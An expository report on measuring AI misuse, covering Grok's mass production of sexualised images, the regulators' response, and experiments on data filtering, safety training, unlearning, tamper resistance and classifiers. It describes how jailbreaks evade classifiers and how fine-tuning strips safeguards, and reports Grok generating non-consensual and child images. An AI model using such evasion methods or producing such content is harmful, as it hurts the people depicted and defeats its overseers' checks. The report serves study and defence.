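The first real restriction came on 8 January (some accounts say the 9th), when X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Verified users had made 22% of the images before then, so the limit could have removed up to 78% of the volume. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction" and left the capability in place.

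On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10%. The timing suggests that xAI had begun filtering requests shortly before the announcement. Part of the drop may also reflect the change in who could use the feature, but paying users had no obvious reason to want fewer such pictures.

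The fix applied only to the public account. Conger and colleagues reported that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes far more explicit output there than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts, and AI Forensics was still finding images of suspected minors on 19 January. Reuters journalists later obtained sexualised pictures from Grok even after telling it that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

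X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, which would mean nearly 7,000 across the platform. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that after X deleted a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image.

xAI's changes therefore worked well against the most visible abuse, and they worked within days. That is itself damaging evidence, because a safeguard that the company could install in two weeks in January was one it could have installed before the launch.

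#### What an assessment could have predicted

A few minutes of testing would have revealed the problem. Even if Grok complied with only half of all requests to undress someone, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be one in 1,024.

X also had several warnings. Apps that "undress" photographs had already shown how people use such tools. Grok's account had published antisemitic posts in mid-2025, and the Commission sent X questions about Grok that September, according to the Commission's statement on IT-Online. The design made large-scale harm likely, because anyone could supply a stranger's photograph and Grok would publish the result.

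An assessor would probably not have foreseen the size of the surge, since it followed a post by the company's owner. But even without the surge, no sensible assessor would have judged the risk acceptable. If sexualised images of children had made up 0.5% of the 311,762 images from the nine quieter days, the same share as in CCDH's sample, Grok would have made about 1,600 of them.

The DSA requires X to assess its platform's risks every year, but Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in its first three reports. In one of them, X calls the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. However, Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that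 X mostly treats these images as content that people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

The omission also matters under the AI Act. Under Recital 118, a company's DSA work is presumed to cover its model as well, but a company that leaves the model out of its DSA report has nothing to support that presumption.

#### The regulators

Governments reacted quickly. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* lists a formal notice from India, a criminal investigation in France, and blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

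The European Commission followed on 26 January. It announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's functions into X in the EU. It also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the case mainly concerns Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, on assessing and mitigating systemic risks. By opening formal proceedings, the Commission took the case over from national authorities. Politis' *'X' Rated* explains that the Commission can now find X in breach or accept binding commitments.

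It had done neither by 3 December 2026, more than ten months later. This is not unusually slow for a DSA case. On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine under the DSA as 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

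The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers, not for these images. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still fighting the fine in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge. A fine over Grok would probably meet the same political resistance.

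Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, is at a later stage but has not reached a verdict. It now covers only X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and the company fixed this. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to cut off payments, advertising or access.

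Both regulators used platform law because they could already enforce it. In January 2026 the AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the EU's ban on systems that make such images was almost a year away. Even with those powers, the Commission would have had to argue that the risk was specific to the most advanced models. Under the DSA it only has to show that X failed to deal with a serious risk on its platform. British law takes a similar approach. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the law treats an AI image that users share on a platform like any other post.

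Platform law covers only the platform, though. The Commission's case concerns Grok's functions within X, while the most explicit images came from Grok's separate app and website. Katten adds that British law does not cover a chatbot at all if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search several websites and it can't generate pornography.

The Code's incident rules would not have stopped the flood of edits either. Even if xAI had recognised a breach of fundamental rights on 31 December, its first report would not have been due until 15 January, the day after it blocked the edits.

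### Hotline counts

Hotlines that collect reports of CSAM receive material generated by many different models. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts check each video against British law, so these figures are among the most reliable available. They include only the videos the analysts found, so the real number is certainly higher. Part of the increase may come from better searching, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

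Report counts can be a poor measure of how often people misuse AI. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house to which technology companies must report child sexual abuse material, received 67,000 reports connected with AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected to train AI models and found matches with known abuse material. Those reports concern existing images in training data and do not show that anyone used AI to make new ones. A company that searches its data thoroughly can therefore appear to have a worse problem than one that does not search.

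### Influence campaigns

Developers also publish accounts of the misuse they detect. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently did not know who they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials issued denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

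The comments, which most resembled the mass-produced falsehoods that people commonly fear, achieved the least. The campaigns did better where people had built something readers might trust, such as a research centre or a byline in a real publication. ChatGPT made the campaigns cheaper to run but did not bring them an audience. The comments' poor results fit the experiments on persuasion, in which passing remarks changed few minds.

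OpenAI's findings are not enough to conclude that such campaigns generally fail, because it can describe only the operators it caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. An official denial is evidence that a claim reached many people, but not that they believed it. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that it is vigilant and that its product did little damage.

### Users in mental distress

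OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (about 1.2 million people) and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (about 560,000). It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (about 1.2 million). The numbers of people are calculated from the 800 million weekly users the company had at the time, and the groups may overlap.

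The numbers are large enough to justify careful safeguards, but they are not proof that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people would have been in crisis without it, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis. Such rare signs are also hard to measure. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged only 0.05% of healthy users, those errors would make up most of the 0.07% of users flagged. Even specialists disagree about what makes a good response. Clinicians who rated the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

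Lawsuits may produce more detailed evidence. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press summarises their complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. More than a dozen private suits allege similar harms. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

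No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. In a lawsuit, lawyers can obtain the complete conversations, and witnesses can describe the person's life before and after they began using the chatbot. This evidence may show how a chatbot contributed to one death, which a percentage can't. It won't show how often that happens, because families sue over the worst outcomes and helpful conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

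### What the counts leave out

All of these numbers combine how much misuse there is with how much of it somebody finds. If a company bans twice as many accounts this year, misuse may have doubled, or its detection may have improved. Biologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods could help. They compare two separate searches:

estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) ÷ found by both

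Suppose a company's filters find 200 abusive accounts and reports from victims lead to 100, with 20 accounts on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 100 ÷ 20, or 1,000, although the company knows of only 280. This estimate assumes the two searches are independent. If both mostly catch careless users, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

The formula doesn't account for misuse that neither search could find. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company has a log of it. Hotlines and researchers may find the resulting images, but usually can't tell which model made them. The Grok case produced unusually good data because Grok posted its images publicly and they were identifiable as its output. These data don't show that Grok caused most of the world's fake intimate images, since competing private tools leave much less evidence.

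The number of people behind the images is also unknown. Three million images could come from 30,000 people who made 100 each, or from 1.5 million who made two each. In the first case the company might solve much of the problem by banning accounts, but in the second it would have to change the product. Developers have the records to work this out, but outside researchers usually see only accounts, and one person can have several.

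The hardest question is what would have happened without AI. Russia and Iran ran influence campaigns long before ChatGPT, and some of Grok's users would have found another app. The sharp rise and fall in Grok's output is stronger evidence than most because both happened on the same platform within weeks. This evidence shows that an easy, public and heavily promoted tool greatly increased the number of images on X, but it does not show how many people would have made similar images elsewhere.

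A company could measure a new safeguard's effect more clearly by first introducing it for a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing the two groups for a few weeks. This may be reasonable for false refusals or emotional dependence, but not for sexual images of children, because the company would knowingly leave half its users able to make them.

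## Experiments on safeguards built into the model

A developer can find out whether a safeguard works without experimenting on its users. It can build two versions of a model, one with the safeguard and one without, and give both the same tests before releasing either. This works particularly well for safeguards built into the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse or to answer more safely, or trying to erase particular knowledge after training.

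Any of these methods may make the model lose useful abilities. Someone who gets hold of the model may also undo the safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples.

### Filtering dangerous biology

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. If the pretraining text contains nothing about making viruses more infectious, the model should know little about it. But it is hard to find and remove documents on that subject among hundreds of millions without also removing ordinary medicine and biology.

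To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of those common in papers on dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the pretraining text. For the last phase of training, which used selected higher-quality text, they also tried a second stage, in which a small language model read the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5%, so nearly half of what the word list caught was probably harmless. The second stage added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, because it read only flagged documents.

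The models had 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The researchers tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version that did not show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

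The filtered models also resisted tampering unusually well. They withstood fine-tuning on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. A model that never learned a subject has to learn it from the beginning, and the attacker has to supply the training text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, so obtaining good training text may be the attacker's main obstacle. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost.

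The filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore protects less when a model has a search engine, although a user who can find the passage could also read it without the model. The experiment can't show whether a much larger model would work out the missing facts from related science.

### Filtering attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

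In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking, in a model of roughly three trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. The company removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

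It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The scores for the two rival or older models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
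| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the attack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering reduced that lead by fewer than ten points. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, so the rest of the lead probably came from better programming in general, which a company that sells a coding assistant can't filter out.

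Filtering seems to have done little harm to the model's useful abilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The unfiltered version's coding score would be a better comparison, because a model can be good at coding even after filtering has reduced its ability.

The 81% is also a minimum. Security specialists publish a lot about software flaws so that others can fix them, and anyone who downloads the model can train it on that material. An attacker would therefore find it much easier to restore hacking skills than to restore the biology knowledge missing from the models that O'Brien and colleagues built.

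### Illegal images from innocent parts

Image models learn from collections of captioned pictures. One of the best known is an index of billions of links compiled by the non-profit LAION, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 images of suspected child abuse in the index, as Fortune (2023) reported. Until then, researchers had long assumed that such models produced child abuse images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children.

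According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, LAION immediately withdrew the index and published a cleaned version eight months later. For the cleaned version, LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and its partners in Canada and at Stanford (LAION, 2024). Cleaning the index does not change models already trained on it.

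Even a perfectly clean index would not solve the problem because, as originally assumed, an image model may combine children with sexual content without having seen the two together, just as it can draw a giraffe in a library without having seen one there. A developer therefore has to remove either the pictures of children or the sexual content from the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

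In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents image models from generating abuse material. They compared more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in pictures. The best found 94% of such pictures, so it would miss three million in a collection containing 50 million. They then trained image models on filtered collections. For legal and ethical reasons they could not test for abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results.

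Filtering made these pictures only slightly harder to obtain, although the children in them looked several years older. Further training removed most of this protection, and the researchers showed that it could do so even with a perfect filter. They conclude that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models less useful. For example, they had more trouble drawing a playground. Using glasses as a substitute for sexual content is a weakness of the study, since glasses are far more common in training data than sexual content would be after a second filter.

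The developer could instead remove the sexual content, which would also help against fake intimate images of adults. But sexual content is harder to define than childhood, and versions of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data could still produce some. Another research team removed every picture of a person and could no longer get its model to draw people. This is effective, but few customers would want such a limited model.

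### Training a model to refuse or to answer safely

Filtering changes what a model knows, while safety training changes how it responds. In the older form of safety training, a model learns to answer acceptable requests in full and refuse unacceptable ones. Its response can then depend on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material in two wordings. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded malicious. A stricter model could refuse both, but it would also turn away people who put on firework displays for a living.

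OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer rather than the apparent motive. Training runs as follows.

1. The company writes rules for each type of harm. For crime, the main question is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm.
2. A reasoning model receives sample requests with the relevant rules attached and writes responses. It can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer. A second model throws out responses that break the rules.
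3. The new model learns to produce the remaining responses, including the reasoning behind them, without having the rules in front of it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the new model responds to more requests, other models grade the responses, and training makes highly graded ones more likely.

The grade, or reward, in the last step is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a good alternative. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

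| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer that breaks the rules slightly | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General explanation without usable details | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the company added the two scores, complete instructions for a weapon would get the same total as a bare refusal. Multiplying them gives both responses zero, so training favors responses that are both safe and useful. As the fourth row shows, a slight breach can still score higher than a careful refusal, so graders have to mark down even small breaches severely on subjects like biological weapons.

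To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, judged responses to 2,000 real requests connected with illegal behaviour. The last column shows how often the reviewers found one model of a pair more helpful than the other. The remaining comparisons were ties.

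| Model | Responses rated safe | More helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, new method | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, new method | 90% | 56% |

The comparison between the two test models is better evidence than the one between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. The test models showed a small gain in safety and a much larger gain in helpfulness. The new method therefore mainly reduces the helpfulness lost to safety training, by replacing false refusals with partial answers. However, OpenAI's automatic graders found that it produced slightly more unsafe responses to openly malicious requests about crime.

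Failures also became less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had the potential for moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But reviewers still rated one in ten of the new models' responses as unsafe, and OpenAI designed and ran the study itself.

Partial answers suit requests for information. If someone asks how thieves steal cars, the model can give an overview of well-known methods, and if someone asks for a false story about polling stations, it can give the correct opening hours. A fake nude picture of a classmate has no harmless partial version, so the model can only refuse.

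Safety training leaves the model's knowledge in place. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites research that describes training centred on refusals as shallow and brittle, because it often teaches a style of response without making the output reliably safe. Someone who can retrain the model can therefore train it to respond differently.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which would be far cheaper than filtering the data and retraining. O'Brien and colleagues compared their data filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods.

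As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next. In circuit breaking, developers attach small sets of new parameters to several layers. They train only these, using one collection of harmless text and one of harmful text, to make the following sum as small as possible:

change in activations on harmless text + similarity between old and new activations on harmful text

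Training should leave the model's activations on a recipe unchanged, but turn its activations on a passage about dangerous biology at right angles to their old direction, so that the similarity between old and new is zero. The later layers then no longer receive the pattern that used to lead to a correct answer. In a stronger variant, researchers also disturb the activations during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, and train the model not to produce it even then.

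In ordinary tests, circuit breaking suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, with similarly minor effects on other abilities. But when the researchers trained the models further on general text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A business that trained a model protected by circuit breaking on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

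The likely reason is that training a finished model rarely reaches its deeper knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, so a little more training can bring an old ability back. Methods that change the model more deeply tend to damage other skills. Developers also struggle to check whether unlearning has worked, because a model that fails a test may have lost the knowledge or may just be unable to retrieve it in the usual way.

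Circuit breaking prevented models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering had failed to do. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. Unlearning is more useful for a model kept on a company's own servers, where the company can prevent most retraining, than for one that anyone can download.

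### Why open-weight models are different

A company that runs a model itself can screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, ban abusive users and fix faults quickly. If it publishes the model's weights (parameters), people can run their own copies without these protections. Each copy includes only the safeguards built into the weights, and its owner can alter those. The company can't update or recall the copies.

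Some open-weight models offer little resistance to misuse even before anyone alters them. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Filtering the training data may have been Moonshot's most important safeguard for Kimi K3's successor.

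Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards tamper-resistant, usually by simulating attacks during training. Until recently each team chose its own tests, which made the results look better than they were. Some reported that their safeguards survived thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in tests by others the best lasted only several hundred. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request is of little use to a criminal if it has lost its abilities.

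Every model, including five with special defences, failed against at least one attack. Most had eight billion parameters or fewer, but two much larger ones were about as vulnerable in preliminary tests. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards. The researchers also applied seven published defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a serious loss of ability. One model with a defence called TAR resisted somewhat better than the others, but the defence had lowered its score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

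The defences did help against a deliberately weakened attack after the researchers tuned them for it, so they might prevent some accidental damage or stop a careless attacker. The study examined only defences that make a model refuse, so it doesn't contradict the better results from filtering. By 2026, researchers had made it fairly hard to restore missing knowledge in small models, but they had not made it hard to remove refusals.

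### Releasing weights when the concern is harmful content

The case for open weights is that they let outsiders examine a model, spread power beyond a few companies and allow research that is impossible through an online service. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models for this reason. Open models can also help counter harmful content. A hotline can run one on its own computers to sort abuse reports without sending the material to a company, and researchers can adapt one to recognise hate speech in a language that large developers neglect.

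Moonshot also makes an argument about hacking that Maier calls serious. It says that defenders can use an open model to check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that its model is no better at attacks than closed models that have been public for at least three months.

An open model carries more risk than a closed model of equal ability, because the closed model has filters, logs and an owner who can withdraw it. This weakens Moonshot's comparison with closed models. Maier also points out that outsiders can't check the comparison, which uses the company's own test.

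The case against releasing model weights is stronger for harmful content than the biology results suggest. An attacker who wants to restore biology knowledge the model lacks needs scarce expert material, and then a laboratory. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a generated picture needs neither, and the harm is done once others see it. The victim can't ask a company to block the user, because no company is involved.

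The harm from an open release therefore depends largely on what it adds to the models people can already get. A new still-image model adds little, but an open model that was clearly better at realistic video or cloned voices could do lasting damage. Developers can reduce uncertainty about the harm by offering a model online and watching how people misuse it before they release the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left less than two weeks to observe misuse.

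The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent covers output that people can reproduce without "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether fine-tuning counts as significant now that guides and ready-made tools have made it easy.

### Which method suits which harm

| Harm | Filtering training data | Refusing or answering safely | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Good for rare facts, unless the model can look them up | Useful in closed models; easy to remove from open ones | A useful extra layer in closed models |
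| Hacking | Modest, because general programming skill remains | Useful, but can obstruct defenders | Hard to separate from ordinary programming |
| Child abuse and intimate images | Necessary, but models can combine what is left | Useful in closed models | Likely to face the same problem of combination |
| Hate speech | Poor | The main method | Poor |
| Falsehoods | Poor | The main method | Poor |

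Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It is less suited to hate speech, because a model needs hardly any special knowledge to insult someone. Two research teams that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggested that a model must have seen such material to recognise and reject it. O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation holds for tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, but not for technical facts. This remains a hypothesis, although it fits both sets of results.

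The same reasoning applies to falsehoods. A model trained on data that doesn't mention a conspiracy theory can't explain what is wrong with it, and one that has never seen a racist code word may repeat it without recognizing its meaning. Most new falsehoods aren't in the training data. A model can falsely report that a town's polling station has closed if it has the town's name and can write a news report. Developers therefore have to control this kind of content mainly through how the model responds, which is the safeguard people can remove most easily from an open-weight model.

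## Experiments on safeguards around the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add protections that a downloaded copy lacks. Among other things, it can use software to check requests and answers, ban people who misuse the service, and limit some abilities to vetted users.

Measure 5.1 of the Code includes filtering and staged access among its examples of safety mitigations. Samwald and colleagues leave the choice of mitigations to the developer but require them to withstand "adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that the safeguards fail.

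### How to build a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers began with written rules, which they call a constitution. The rules list what to block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as school chemistry or a list of common medicines. The second list is essential because a classifier that doesn't learn what is allowed will block too much.

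Next, a language model without refusal training wrote requests for every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or disguised them with known jailbreaking methods. Anthropic added harmless text from outside contractors and did not use its customers' conversations for this. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

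The trained classifier gives each text a score, and the service blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In later tests, Anthropic set the threshold so that a classifier blocked 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check at the end would come too late. The output classifier therefore updates its estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful after every token, and the service stops the answer when the score crosses a threshold. Even a short delay in stopping matters. Sharma and colleagues traced one tester's apparent success against the whole system to a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

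### From the first version to the second

Anthropic tested an early prototype of its safeguards and a later version in different ways. It invited 405 people to find a "universal jailbreak" for the prototype, meaning a single method that works on most forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

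The later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 14% to over 95% in automated tests. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

Anthropic's testers then found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. These methods also made the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another.

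Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that scores each answer together with its question. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they added a lighter first check. This was a probe, a small formula applied to activations the model already computes. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, and a combination of the two scores decides the outcome.

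In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer scored together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
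| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the old filter's compute, not the model's. If the old filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the final one adds less than 1%.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The evidence that this system resists attacks better than the old one is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers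 in sequence, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The rate includes any requests that should be refused, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of requests.

### Filters for hacking

Google has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes, and none of the methods did much to stop attackers who adapted to them.

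Reflection has built a similar probe for its Beam model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested it on records of AI agents at work, divided into short passages that each contain one request or action. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless records. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. With 64 simultaneous users and an additional chip for the probe, output slowed by 0.6%.

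The researchers also replayed attacks that Gray Swan's testers had made on Beam, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The drop is probably overstated, because attackers can't adapt to the probe in a replay. The calculation also counts an attack as blocked even if the alarm comes only at the end of the answer, when a user may already have read most of it.

### Why most alarms can be false

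Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

harmful requests flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The filter classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly, yet only 9% of its alarms are justified because harmful requests are rare. The share of requests that are harmful is called the base rate. The next table shows results for the same filter when only the number of harmful requests changes.

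| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Weapons requests to a general chatbot are probably rare, which would put them near the top of the table. Sexualised edits made up around half of the output of Grok's public account in January 2026, a higher share than in the bottom row. A filter on that account would have raised few false alarms relative to true ones.

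When harmful requests are rare, the company can't have people check every alarm. At three minutes each, the 1,099 alarms in the first example would take 55 hours. A service with a billion requests a day would need almost 7,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. They would also read ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. Many of the harmless ones would come from nurses, chemists and crime novelists, who have good reasons to ask questions that look suspicious and may have included private details.

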